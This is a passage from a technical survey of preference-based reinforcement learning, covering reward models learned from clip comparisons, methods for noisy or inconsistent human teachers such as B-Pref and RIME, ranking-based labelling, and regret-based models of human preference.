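ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ) is the reward model after one training step on task i. The program therefore scores a starting point by how well the model predicts after that step, even if it predicts poorly beforehand.

On a new task, the program trains the reward model from this starting point. After each batch of answers, it resets the model to this starting point and retrains it on all the answers so far. Continuing from the latest version instead gave worse results.

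Hejna and Sadigh pre-trained on ten Meta-World tasks and tested on six others, using a twentieth as many comparisons as PEBBLE's largest budgets. For opening a drawer, for example, they used 1,250 comparisons instead of 25,000. The agents succeeded almost every time on nearly all the tasks and matched SAC on every task except pressing a button. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from so few comparisons.

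The twentyfold saving doesn't count the answers for the ten earlier tasks. Hejna and Sadigh computed these from known rewards, which takes no human effort in simulation. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefO2O*, put the number of answers at 10,000 or more. A person who took three to five seconds per comparison would need 8 to 14 hours to answer 10,000. That could be worthwhile if the robot will learn many more tasks, but hardly if it will learn only one or two easy ones.

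Human teachers, unlike synthetic ones, also often saw no difference between the two clips in the pairs that the reward models disagreed about most. Hejna and Sadigh let them skip these pairs and mixed in more randomly chosen ones. On the Meta-World tasks, people found the pre-trained agents' clips easier to compare than PEBBLE's, probably because the pre-trained agents were already handling objects. However, pre-training can also mislead. A robot can close a door by slamming its arm into it, but the pre-trained reward model gave higher rewards for taking hold of the handle first.

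The few-shot method did poorly when Wang and colleagues tested it with a more realistic amount of data, 100 human comparisons on each of two or three earlier tasks and 100 on the new one. Their own method, PrefO2O, uses the same comparisons from the earlier tasks and none from the new one.

The method first encodes each clip as a short list of numbers and describes a pair of clips by the difference between their lists. Another network compresses these differences into a space where pairs from different tasks overlap, while keeping the information about which clip people preferred. A reward model, trained at the same time on the clip encodings, gives the agent its first rewards on the new task.

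As the agent practises, the program matches pairs of the agent's clips to the old, labelled pairs. It uses optimal transport, which matches two sets of points with the least total mismatch. The program gives each new pair the label that most of its matches have. It gives that label less weight if the matches conflict or the pair looks unlike anything in the old data.

On simulated manipulation and walking tasks, PrefO2O's agents matched or beat agents trained on the true reward. Success rates fell by only 5 to 15 percentage points when the old comparisons came from a different robot. Wang and colleagues then moved policies trained in simulation to a physical arm. It stacked cubes in 7 of 10 attempts and put an object in a container in 6 of 10, compared with 2 and 1 for an earlier transfer method.

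These results are impressive, but the teacher answers no questions about the new task and so gives no information about its goal. Faced with a half-open drawer, the program couldn't tell whether to open or close it unless something in its observations indicated the goal. A general sense of good work can carry over. The preferences that PrefO2O learned were closely related to how fast the arm approached the object and how direct its path was. That may be nearly enough on benchmarks where each scene has one obvious thing to do. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes related tasks, and that learning a preference about a quality absent from all the earlier preferences remains an open problem.

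### Constraining how the reward model trains

The ordinary loss does not depend on what happens when an agent trains on the learned reward. Meta-Reward-Net, which Liu, Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses the agent's Q-function to adjust the reward model. It trains the Q-function for one step on the current rewards and measures how well the updated Q-values predict the teacher's answers. It then works backwards through that step to find the change in the reward model that would improve those predictions. Because the Q-function trains on the whole replay buffer, experience that the teacher never saw also influences the reward.

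*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) sets up a similar two-level problem, in which the inner level trains a policy for a given reward model and the outer level fits the reward model to comparisons of clips from that policy.

Metcalf and colleagues see a risk in Meta-Reward-Net. If the agent's own learning helps determine the reward, the agent may bias the reward towards what it already does. They call for further investigation.

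Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STAR*, constrain the reward model more directly. Under the ordinary loss, a wider gap between the preferred clip and the other is always better. Widening the gap from 5 to 10 cuts the loss from 0.007 to 0.00005, so training never stops pushing the two sums apart, and the model becomes far surer of itself than a few hundred answers can justify. STAR replaces each answer with a slightly hedged one, counting it as a preference of 1 − ε for the chosen clip and ε for the other. The loss is then lowest when the gap equals

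ln[(1 − ε) / ε]

which is 4.6 for ε = 0.01 and 2.2 for ε = 0.1. Any wider gap raises the loss. Christiano and colleagues' assumption that 10% of answers are random works differently, since it limits the cost of a wrong answer but still favours an ever wider gap after a right one. Small budgets worked best with a larger ε, as one would expect if overfitting is the problem.

STAR also constrains the policy to reduce overestimation of action values. Training the policy shifts it towards actions with high estimated values, including those that are high by mistake, and these inflated values enter the Q-function's training target. STAR trains a second, more conservative Q-function that uses only next actions recorded in the replay buffer, and it penalises the policy for moving away from the actions to which this function assigns high values. On a running task, the value estimates were 32% too high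 with SURF, 25% with Meta-Reward-Net and 7% with STAR.

| Task | Full STAR | Without hedged answers | Without cautious values | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, run (return) | 714 | 609 | 580 | 492 |
| Window Open (success) | 65% | 50% | 41% | 10% |
| Sweep Into (success) | 81% | 60% | 51% | 42% |

On every task, removing the cautious values hurt performance more than removing the hedged answers. Much of the gain therefore comes from how the agent uses its rewards, and that part would be possible even if the teacher's answers were as limited as before.

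SURF's pseudo-labels increase the reward model's confidence about clips that nobody has judged, while STAR's hedged answers reduce its confidence, even about clips that somebody has judged. Both papers report large gains over PEBBLE, but later comparisons don't settle which method works better. The table gives average scores as a fraction of SAC's, from two sets of experiments that shared five tasks.

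| Method | Metcalf and colleagues | Bai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| RUNE | 0.46 | – |
| SURF | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Meta-Reward-Net | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| REED (contrastive) | 0.64 | – |
| STAR | – | 0.94 |

SURF beat PEBBLE in one set of tests and lost to it in the other. The two sets used different budgets, and Metcalf and colleagues averaged scores over all of training. In both sets, the researchers' own method came first. Meta-Reward-Net is the only method here that outscored PEBBLE in both sets and was not tested only by its inventors' colleagues, though Bai is an author of both Meta-Reward-Net and STAR.

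Bai and colleagues also tested STAR offline, with comparisons from real people. It averaged 58.7 on four ant mazes and 91.5 on four locomotion tasks, where the best competing method averaged 55.9 and 88.7. On four arm tasks it came second, with 77.0 against 79.3. These margins are much smaller than the 29.7% improvement in the paper's abstract. STAR's agents also learned a backflip from 50 human comparisons, but PEBBLE had needed the same number four years earlier.

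### Asking for rankings

A question with more possible answers can yield more information. Ten clips can be ranked in 3,628,800 orders, so a full ranking carries up to 21.8 bits. It also implies an answer for each of the 45 possible pairs, but those answers carry less than 45 bits in total because many follow from the others. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C.

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) tested rankings on a driving simulator and a lunar-landing game, with 25 questions per run. Ranking three options worked as well for learning the reward function as picking the best of five. This is consistent with the amount of information in each answer, which is up to 2.6 bits for the ranking and 2.3 for the pick. When both methods used the same number of options, ranking was significantly better.

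This demands more of the person, who has to watch ten clips and keep them all in mind. Hejna and Sadigh chose pairwise comparisons partly because rankings are harder for people to give. But researchers can build a ranking from ordinary pairwise answers.

SeqRank, which Hwang and colleagues proposed in 2023, shows the teacher each new clip alongside the previous one. If B beats A and then C beats B, the program adds "C beats A" without asking the teacher. If C loses to B, the chain of inferences ends because the program can't tell how A and C compare. On average, this method yields about 1.4 training pairs per answer.

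Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, build complete ranked lists with a method called LiRE. The teacher first compares a new clip with the one in the middle of the list. If the teacher prefers the new clip, the next comparison is with the middle clip of the upper half, and so on until the new clip has a place in the list. Clips that the teacher calls equal share a place. Ranking ten clips this way takes at most 25 answers and gives 45 pairs for training the reward model.

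Each two-way answer in LiRE still carries at most one bit, so no procedure can guarantee a full ranking of ten clips in fewer than 22 answers. Twenty-five separate comparisons would also have covered 50 clips instead of 10. In return, the list hints at how strong each preference is. Two unconnected answers, that B beats A and D beats C, don't show which preference is stronger. If eight other clips lie between A and B, the reward model has to fit all the gaps between them, so it estimates a large gap between A and B. This is only a guess, because the list doesn't show whether it contains nine mediocre clips and one superb one.

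In Choi and colleagues' experiments, a list built from 100 answers held about 47 clips and gave about 11 training pairs per answer. They trained agents offline on eight Meta-World tasks with 500 answers from a synthetic teacher. The average success rate was 40% with separate pairs, 75% with LiRE and 86% with the true reward.

But LiRE also changes the Bradley–Terry formula, predicting the chance that A beats B as R(A) / [R(A) + R(B)], with all rewards positive. The prediction now depends on the ratio of the two sums. To express the same degree of preference, two good clips therefore need a wider gap than two poor ones, which helps the agent to tell good behaviour from nearly good. Choi and colleagues separated the two changes:

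| Task | Pairs, usual formula | Lists, usual formula | Pairs, new formula | Lists, new formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box | 10% | 23% | 11% | 52% |
| Turning a dial | 50% | 66% | 77% | 79% |
| Pulling a lever | 51% | 58% | 70% | 96% |

On the dial task, the new formula accounts for nearly all of the gain and requires no extra work from the teacher. On the box task, neither change helped much without the other. SeqRank with the new formula averaged 62% over the eight tasks, so complete lists seem to be better than short chains.

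A mistake does more harm when clips are ranked in a list. Suppose a new clip is better than all nine in the list, but the teacher wrongly prefers the middle one. Even if every later answer is correct, the clip ends up just below the middle, and five of its nine implied comparisons are wrong. LiRE still did better than separate pairs when Choi and colleagues flipped up to 30% of the synthetic answers. On the lever task, it did better with 30% of the answers wrong than separate pairs did with none wrong. They also report that it worked with answers from real people.

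People may find it harder to judge small differences. As a new clip nears its place in the list, the teacher has to compare it with clips of almost the same quality, much like the look-alike pairs that Hejna and Sadigh's participants struggled with. A person can call such pairs ties, but when Choi and colleagues made their synthetic teacher call more ties, LiRE lost much of its advantage, and nearly all of it on a button-pressing task.

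## Wrong and inconsistent answers

Most of the experiments so far used a synthetic teacher that never made a mistake. Human teachers do make mistakes, and the harm depends on which comparisons they get wrong as well as on how many. Write P for the chance that a reliable teacher would prefer clip A to clip B, and N for the chance that the actual teacher gives the opposite answer. The chance that the actual teacher picks A is then

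P′ = (1 − N) × P + N × (1 − P)

Random slips, such as pressing the wrong key, are equally likely for every pair. If slips flip 10% of answers, a 90% preference for one clip becomes 82%. Slips move every preference towards 50% but can't reverse it unless they flip more than half of the answers, so with enough comparisons the reward model can still learn which clip is better. The number of comparisons needed grows quickly as slips become more common. An answer carries at most 0.53 bits of information when 10% of answers are wrong, and at most 0.12 bits when 30% are.

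Teachers make more mistakes when two clips are almost equally good, but these mistakes usually do little harm because the reward model only learns to reverse a small difference. Short-sighted judgement is worse in principle because its errors are all biased in the same direction, so collecting more answers doesn't cancel them out. For example, a teacher who judges mainly by how a clip ends will favour one that starts badly and recovers over one that is steady throughout.

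More generally, N can depend on anything the clips show. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) gives the example of a football that is hard to see. Suppose the ball is hidden in 10% of pairs, and the teacher gets nine out of ten of those wrong and everything else right. The overall error rate is only 9%, but N is 90% for the pairs with a hidden ball, so the reward model learns the wrong preference there. These errors are also harder to detect than random ones, which contradict the answers about similar clips. When the ball is hidden, the answers about similar clips mostly agree with each other, so the occasional correct answer looks like the mistake.

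### B-Pref's simulated teachers

B-Pref uses one short program to simulate several kinds of imperfect teacher. For each pair of clips, the program takes these steps:

1. If even the better clip has a true summed reward below a threshold δ_skip, the teacher declines to answer, and the program discards the pair.
2. If the two sums differ by less than a threshold δ_equal, the teacher calls a tie.
3. Otherwise the teacher picks clip A with probability 1 / [1 + exp(β × (S(B) − S(A)))]. S is the sum over the clip's steps of γ^(H−t) × r, where r is the true reward at step t and H is the number of steps.
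4. With probability ε, the teacher then reports the opposite of that choice.

The rationality constant β controls how reliably the teacher picks the clip with the higher S. The choice is random at β = 0 and becomes certain as β grows. A γ below 1 gives the earlier steps less weight. Lee and colleagues defined six teachers by starting from a perfect one and changing one setting at a time.

| Teacher | Setting | Behaviour |
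|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β infinite, γ = 1, all others 0 | Always picks the higher sum |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Errs more often when the sums are close |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | δ_skip above 0 | Declines to answer when both clips are poor |
| Equal | δ_equal above 0 | Calls close pairs ties |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Judges mostly by the end of the clip |

The two thresholds rise as the agent improves, because each is 10% of the current agent's average reward per clip. If the agent averages 500 over 1,000 steps, it averages 25 over a 50-step clip, so each threshold is 2.5. For the Myopic teacher, the last 7 steps of a 50-step clip count for more than the other 43 combined. The Stoc teacher's error rate depends on the scale of the rewards. If one 50-step clip averages 0.50 per step and another averages 0.52, their sums differ by 1, and the teacher picks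 the worse clip 27% of the time.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and a PPO version of the 2017 method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs per setting. PEBBLE did better on most of them. Both methods did fairly well with the Oracle, Equal and Skip teachers but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc, the two that give wrong answers at random. Shifting most of the questions to early or late in training brought no large gain.

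On the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot, the Equal and Skip teachers were more useful than the Oracle. One likely reason is that the Oracle has to choose a winner even when the two sums are almost identical, and training on that answer pushes the model's estimates of them apart. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) later reported the same pattern on that task, where PEBBLE's return averaged 620 with the Oracle, 743 with Equal and 776 with Skip. These averages come from only five runs that varied widely, so the differences could be due to chance. With the Myopic teacher the return averaged 623, so short-sightedness does not seem to have done any harm there, but on a two-legged walking task it lowered the return from 877 to 763. The end of a walking clip usually looks much like the rest of it, so these tasks may understate the problem.

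Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which counts each answer as a 95% preference for the chosen clip and 5% for the other. The gain was marginal, which isn't surprising, because when one clip's predicted reward sum is 10 points higher, a wrong answer still pushes the two sums together with a strength of 0.95 instead of 1. They presented label smoothing as the correction that Christiano and colleagues had used in 2017. But that correction assumes that 10% of answers are random and changes the model's prediction rather than the label. This makes such a wrong answer almost harmless, so the label smoothing result isn't evidence against the 2017 correction.

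Researchers still use these teachers. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts all the imperfect ones to a setting where people rate single clips as good or bad.

### How RIME sorts the answers

Cheng and colleagues designed RIME to find wrong answers and remove or reverse them. It relies on the common observation that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a wrong answer should have an unusually high loss early in training.

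How high follows from a short calculation. Suppose the loss on correct answers never exceeds ρ. The reward model then gives every correct answer a probability of at least exp(−ρ), which leaves at most 1 − exp(−ρ) for the wrong one. The loss on a wrong answer is therefore at least

−ln[1 − exp(−ρ)] ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2

If ρ is 0.1, this comes to 2.35. RIME adds some slack to the figure, because clips of new behaviour can have a high loss even when the teacher is right:

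threshold = −ln ρ + ρ/2 + b × s

where s is the standard deviation of the losses and b falls from 3 to 1 during training. In practice, ρ is the highest loss among the answers that the program trusted at the last update. With ρ = 0.1 and s = 0.5, the threshold falls from 3.85 to 2.85. At each update the program does the following:

1. It keeps every answer whose loss is below the threshold.
2. It reverses every answer whose loss is above 6.9, which means that the reward model gave that answer a chance of less than 0.1%.
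3. It leaves out the answers in between, and trains the reward model on the rest.

All this requires a reward model that is already roughly right, and a new one isn't. RIME therefore gives the reward model a warm start. During PEBBLE's exploration phase, before the teacher has answered anything, the model learns to predict the agent's novelty reward, rescaled to between −1 and 1. When the comparisons begin, the agent keeps both its policy and its Q-function. PEBBLE resets the Q-function at that point, and Cheng and colleagues found that performance then dropped sharply, especially when some answers were wrong.

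The table gives average returns for the walking tasks and success rates for the arm tasks. The comparisons are answered by a synthetic teacher that flips a fixed share of its answers. The larger budget is twice the number of comparisons shown, except for Hammer, where it is four times that number.

| Task (comparisons) | RIME, 10% wrong | RIME, 20% | RIME, 30% | RIME, 30%, larger budget | PEBBLE, 30%, larger budget |
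|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk (500) | 909 | 806 | 493 | 741 | 431 |
| Quadruped, walk (2,000) | 484 | 400 | 117 | 301 | 125 |
| Button Press (10,000) | 100% | 92% | 39% | 80% | 22% |
| Hammer (20,000) | 47% | 41% | 2% | 59% | 9% |

RIME helped, but at a 30% error rate it needed many more comparisons to make up for the lost information. Both parts of the method, the warm start and the sorting, contributed. On the Walker task at that error rate, PEBBLE scored 431. Adding only the warm start raised the score to 483, adding only sorting raised it to 457, and adding both raised it to 741.

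A much simpler rule, which drops the highest-loss answers, up to 30% of the total, did nearly as well on two of the four tasks (295 on Quadruped and 74% on Button Press). However, its cut-off happened to match the true error rate, which nobody would know with a human teacher.

Cheng and colleagues averaged results over five error rates and found that SURF, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net all did worse than plain PEBBLE on each of six tasks. These methods are meant to learn more from each comparison, which apparently includes the wrong ones. SURF had the largest drop on the Walker task, averaging 211 against PEBBLE's 692.

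*TREND* (2025) copes with wrong answers by training three reward models, each on low-loss answers selected by the others. With 40% of answers wrong, it succeeded about 40% of the time on a task where PEBBLE failed completely, but it also needs demonstrations. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) summarises the whole set of preferred clips and rewards behaviour that resembles the summary, instead of fitting individual pairs. Its scores stayed stable as the error rate rose from 0 to 20%, whereas the scores of some competing methods fell by up to 73% on particular datasets.

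Teachers can also contradict each other. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) tested a method for handling such disagreements on teams of 100 simulated teachers, each with its own random B-Pref settings. According to Cheng and colleagues, the method needed about 100 times as many comparisons as RIME.

### When the errors follow a pattern

Li and colleagues tested RIME against errors that depend on the clips. They kept the overall error rate fixed and changed which answers were wrong. The table shows RIME's return on the Cheetah running task, averaged over five runs.

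| Which answers are wrong | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random selection | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Mostly pairs of similar clips | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| Mostly pairs that differ in joint torque | 642 | 594 | 440 | 114 |
| Pairs that the reward model scores as closest | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Similar clips that the model also scores as close | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |

Errors on pairs that the reward model scored as close did the most damage here, and RIME's calculation may explain why. If the model gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, the loss is 0.69 whichever one the teacher picks. That is far below the threshold in the example above, so RIME would keep a wrong answer as trustworthy. A half-trained reward model can give close scores to two clips of very different quality, and it has the most to learn from those pairs.

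The pattern varied by task. On the Walker task with 30% of answers wrong, RIME's average return was 363 with random errors, 498 with errors on the model's closest pairs, and 625 with errors linked to torque. Li and colleagues suggest that RIME can detect the torque errors because they share an obvious feature. Errors that combined misleading clips with model uncertainty were the most consistently harmful. With 10% of answers wrong, all three versions of these combined errors led to lower average returns than random errors on all three walking and running tasks. With standard deviations of 70 to 200 points, many of the individual differences could be due to chance.

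RIME often lost its advantage over methods with no protection against errors. It failed to be consistently the best method in 94% of cases on the Cheetah task, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. SURF often came last, probably because its pseudo-labels spread the teacher's errors. RUNE was the most stable, although it had done worse than PEBBLE on every task in Cheng and colleagues' tests with random errors. So a method that handles one kind of error well may not handle another well. RIME is the only specialised method these experiments show failing, because Li and colleagues could not test TREND without its code.

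A high error rate can also do less harm when most of the errors are on similar clips. In a pole-balancing task, 46% of a small vision-language model's answers were wrong, mostly on images that looked alike, and the agent still learned. It failed completely when the same share of answers was wrong at random.

### People compared with synthetic teachers

The experiments above rely on guesses about how people make mistakes. In their 2018 Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues also collected answers from contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning. The contractors' answers worked better than synthetic ones on BeamRider and about as well on most other games, but clearly worse on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

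The contractors made mistakes in 5 to 10% of comparisons. When the researchers added random errors to the synthetic answers at that rate, most scores hardly changed, although the score on Montezuma's Revenge fell sharply. Random errors alone therefore can't explain the results on Breakout and Pong. The contractors also judged play by somewhat different criteria from the games' scoring. In Breakout and Pong they put hitting the ball ahead of scoring, so the agent was sometimes rewarded for dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. Their attempts to steer exploration, described earlier, also left the agent stuck in repetitive behaviour.

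Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, made a more direct comparison. They recruited 2,033 people to teach a simulated walker to stand, walk and run. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority answer became the label. Each agent received 1,000 labels over ten rounds, with the last round at step 190,000 of 500,000. The table gives returns as a fraction of those SAC achieved with the true reward, averaged over ten runs.

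| Stage of training | Teacher | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the last round | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Up to the last round | Synthetic | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last round | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| After the last round | Synthetic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

After the first round, when both teachers had judged the same clips, people were the better teachers on all three tasks. On walking, the score was 0.87 with human answers and 0.69 with synthetic ones. Yet the majority human answer matched the synthetic teacher's on only 58 to 75% of pairs, depending on the task. Some of the mismatches were ties, which people often called and the synthetic teacher never did. Metcalf and colleagues think these weaker preferences helped, which fits B-Pref's results with the Equal teacher.

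One proposed explanation for the later gap is that people struggle to guide an agent whose behaviour is already close to the target. The agent that people taught to walk was actually running, with both feet off the ground at once. But the participants agreed with each other more in the later rounds. Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) rose from about 0.1 to 0.45, and it should have fallen if people had simply been confused. They may instead have shared a standard that differed from the programmed reward, which would lower their agents' scores on that reward. Agreement was also a poor guide to which labels were useful. After the first round, training on the 100 pairs with the most agreement gave worse results than training on 100 random pairs, both for standing (0.55 against 0.66) and for walking (0.56 against 0.87).

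Instructions greatly affect how often people err. For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) hired about 100 crowd workers to label clips from existing datasets, showed them five examples with explanations, and discarded labels from those who did badly on test questions. On a task of turning left in traffic, these measures raised agreement with the researchers' own answers to 98%. By contrast, Cheng and colleagues told five students only that a simulated hopper should do backflips, and nearly 40% of the students' answers contradicted an expert's reward function.

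RIME still learned repeated backflips from 100 of the students' answers, and did much better than PEBBLE. If 40% of the answers had been wrong at random, all 100 together would have carried at most 3 bits of information. Either most of the errors fell on pairs where they mattered little, or the expert's reward was a poor standard for judging the answers. Some disagreement with a programmed reward clearly isn't due to carelessness. Yuan and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kim and colleagues in which experts' answers often disagreed with synthetic ones. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers could see each clip's true return, and in some comparisons most of them still chose the clip with the lower return because the other looked clumsy. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found in a human study that people's beliefs about what the agent can do also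 affect their answers.

### How far synthetic results carry over

For a well-explained task with a clear goal, synthetic answers seem to be a reasonable substitute for human ones during most of training. Yuan and colleagues' offline experiments also suggest this. With one standard learning algorithm and reward model, agents averaged 73.3 on nine locomotion datasets with crowd labels and 73.7 with synthetic ones. On three driving tasks, they succeeded 71% of the time with crowd labels and 63% with synthetic ones. On Breakout, they scored 33.5 with crowd labels and 3.0 with synthetic ones, whereas Ibarz and colleagues found that synthetic labels did better. But offline agents can do well even with a meaningless reward, so similar scores don't show that agents learned the same thing from both kinds of label.

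Final performance carries over less reliably. Most papers report performance at the end of training, but Metcalf and colleagues' agents would have looked nearly equal if the experiment had stopped at step 190,000.

It is also uncertain whether methods rank the same with human teachers as with simulated ones. Metcalf and colleagues trained only one method with both kinds of teacher, and they note that earlier studies usually tested only the newly proposed method with human answers. RIME did beat PEBBLE with the five students as well as with synthetic errors, which is encouraging, but this result covers only one task. Testing with random errors at a realistic rate can't resolve the uncertainty, because the human errors described here were often not random. Cheng and colleagues call for simulated teachers that err more like people do. Li and colleagues plan user studies to measure how often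 non-experts make errors that depend on the clip, which anyone choosing between RIME and plain PEBBLE would need to know.

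## What a preference between two clips expresses

A perfect synthetic teacher picks the clip with the higher summed reward, and researchers usually count a human answer that contradicts this choice as a mistake. Some of these answers may not be mistakes, because the person may have judged the clips by something other than summed reward.

The standard model makes several assumptions, all open to doubt. It assumes that people add up the rewards inside a clip and ignore what came before and what will follow. It also assumes that the reward for a step depends only on the state and action at that step, and that every step counts equally towards the total.

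### Summed reward against regret

Suppose a robot has to reach a goal 10 steps away, and every step costs 1 point. In one clip it takes 3 steps towards the goal, and in another it takes 3 steps away from it. Both clips have a summed reward of −3, so the standard model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either one. Almost anyone would prefer the first clip, which leaves the robot 7 steps from the goal instead of 13.

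In 2022, Knox and colleagues proposed that people respond to regret. Write V*(s) for the return that the best policy would get from state s, and Q*(s, a) for the return if the agent first takes action a and then follows the best policy. The regret of one step is

V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

which is 0 for a best action and positive for any other. The regret of a clip is the total over its steps. If nothing in the environment is random, the values of the states in between cancel out, which leaves

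regret = V*(start) − [summed reward + V*(end)]

For the robot, V*(start) is −10. The first clip ends in a state worth −7, so its regret is −10 − (−3 − 7) = 0. The second ends in a state worth −13, so its regret is −10 − (−3 − 13) = 6. The predicted chance of preferring clip A has the same form as before, with regret in place of summed reward:

P(A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(regret(A) − regret(B))]

This gives the first clip a 99.8% chance.

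The standard model leaves out the values of the start and end states. These values matter most in tasks where the reward stays constant until the end, such as chess, football or a race to a goal. Knox and colleagues also describe two clips, one of a car speeding towards a brick wall and one of a car escaping the wall with a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward because the crash hasn't happened yet.

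The two models also treat luck differently. A clip of someone buying a lottery ticket and winning has a high summed reward, but its regret is the same as if the ticket had lost, because regret depends only on the decision. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) consider a third possibility, that people judge how much a clip improved the agent's prospects, whether through decisions or luck. Without randomness, this gives the same predictions as regret. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and on how the question is asked.

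### The delivery experiment

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The participants learned to steer a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination added 50 points, hitting a sheep subtracted 50, and each move subtracted 1 or 2 depending on the road surface. Coins added 1 point and roadblocks subtracted 1. The instructions presented the points as dollars. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

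On answers not used for fitting, the average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. So the regret model typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward and 50% for guessing. Regret predicted better, but neither model predicted individual answers well.

Another test compared only pairs with the same difference in summed reward. People still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. The standard model predicts no such tendency.

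The researchers also learned rewards from these answers and computed the best policy for each. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to nearly optimal policies, though the regret model's were almost always slightly better. With 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to nearly optimal policies more often. The test gave the summed-reward model an advantage, because the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve its results. Without that batch, its policies did worse than random movement.

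The result comes from one small grid, and the participants had been taught the reward beforehand, so it is hard to know how far it extends to robots. But the task didn't unfairly favour the regret model. That model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, and Knox and colleagues designed the task so that the best route was hard to find and bad driving was easy to spot.

### What regret reveals about the reward

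Knox and colleagues also prove that if the teacher's answers are based on regret, a reward that fits unlimited answers about every pair of clips has the same best policies as the teacher's own reward. The proof works because a clip has zero regret only if all its actions are best actions, so the clips the teacher ranks highest show which actions are best in every state.

Summed reward offers no such guarantee. In the earlier example of an even gamble between losing 10 points and winning a prize, a teacher who always picked the higher sum gave the same answers whether the prize was 9 or 11. A teacher who judges by regret gives different answers for the two prizes. With a prize of 11, gambling is worth 0.5 points on average, so playing safe for 0 has a regret of 0.5, and the teacher prefers the gamble even in a clip where it lost. With a prize of 9, the teacher prefers playing safe.

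Regret also determines the reward's zero point. If every step costs 1 point until the robot reaches its goal, a teacher who judges by regret prefers clips that approach the goal. If every step earns 1 point instead, the teacher prefers clips that avoid it. In both cases, the clips being compared have the same total reward.

Knox and colleagues tested whether this helps with limited data by generating 100 random delivery grids and having each model learn from synthetic answers that followed its own rule. The regret model found a nearly optimal policy more often, whatever the number of answers. So regret-based answers seem more informative, provided that people actually give them.

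Regret is hard to compute because V* and Q* depend on the best policy, which can change with every update to the reward model, and retraining an agent thousands of times while fitting a reward is impractical. Knox and colleagues avoided this by preparing a set of policies in advance and recording what each would encounter from every state. If a policy would cross 9 road squares and collect 2 coins, its value is 9 times the reward for a road square plus 2 times the reward for a coin, whatever those rewards are. The program then estimates V* from the policies in the set that score highest under the current reward.

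The method takes little computation, but it needs a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, as many methods did before 2017. The estimate can also be too low if no policy in the set is close to the best one. Knox and colleagues only sketch how to extend the method to other kinds of reward.

### An advantage mistaken for a reward

Knox and colleagues offered an explanation in 2023 for why systems built on summed reward work with human teachers even if people judge by regret. The standard method fits a function whose total over a clip predicts the teacher's answers. If the answers depend on regret, the function that fits them is the optimal advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is regret with the sign reversed. The method then uses this function as the agent's reward.

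In the robot example, the true reward is −1 for every step. The advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away, because the robot uses one step to move away and needs another to return. An agent that maximises its total advantage still goes straight to the goal. Maximising total advantage also leads to optimal behaviour in any other task where the highest advantage in every state is exactly 0, because no policy can then total more than 0, and only the best actions achieve that total.

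Mistaking the advantage for a reward can even help. The robot can't learn which way to go from the true reward until it has reached the goal, but it can learn this from the advantage after one step. In tests on 100 grid worlds, a standard algorithm learned faster from a learned advantage than from the true reward. This may partly explain why Christiano and colleagues' agents did better on Enduro with human answers than with the game's score.

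The mix-up does harm when the learned advantage is off by a constant, which comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal. Suppose the learned advantage is 1.5 too high at every step. A step towards the goal then earns 1.5 and a step away earns −0.5, so the robot gains 1 point each time it steps away and back, and it never finishes. If the error is only 0.5, each round trip loses 1 point, and the robot still heads for the goal. In tasks where the agent should keep going, a learned advantage that is too low can make it end the episode early.

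Knox and colleagues measured how often this matters in 1,080 runs on small grids. They compared agents that treated the learned function as a reward with agents that took the action with the highest advantage. Performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, they had correctly predicted the better approach from whether the agent could gain by going round in a loop.

The mistake is therefore harmless if all episodes have the same length, and usually harmless otherwise. Letting clips run past the end of an episode, with zero reward there, brought the highest advantage in each state closer to 0 but didn't remove the error completely. Knox and colleagues warn against relying on the standard model for this reason.

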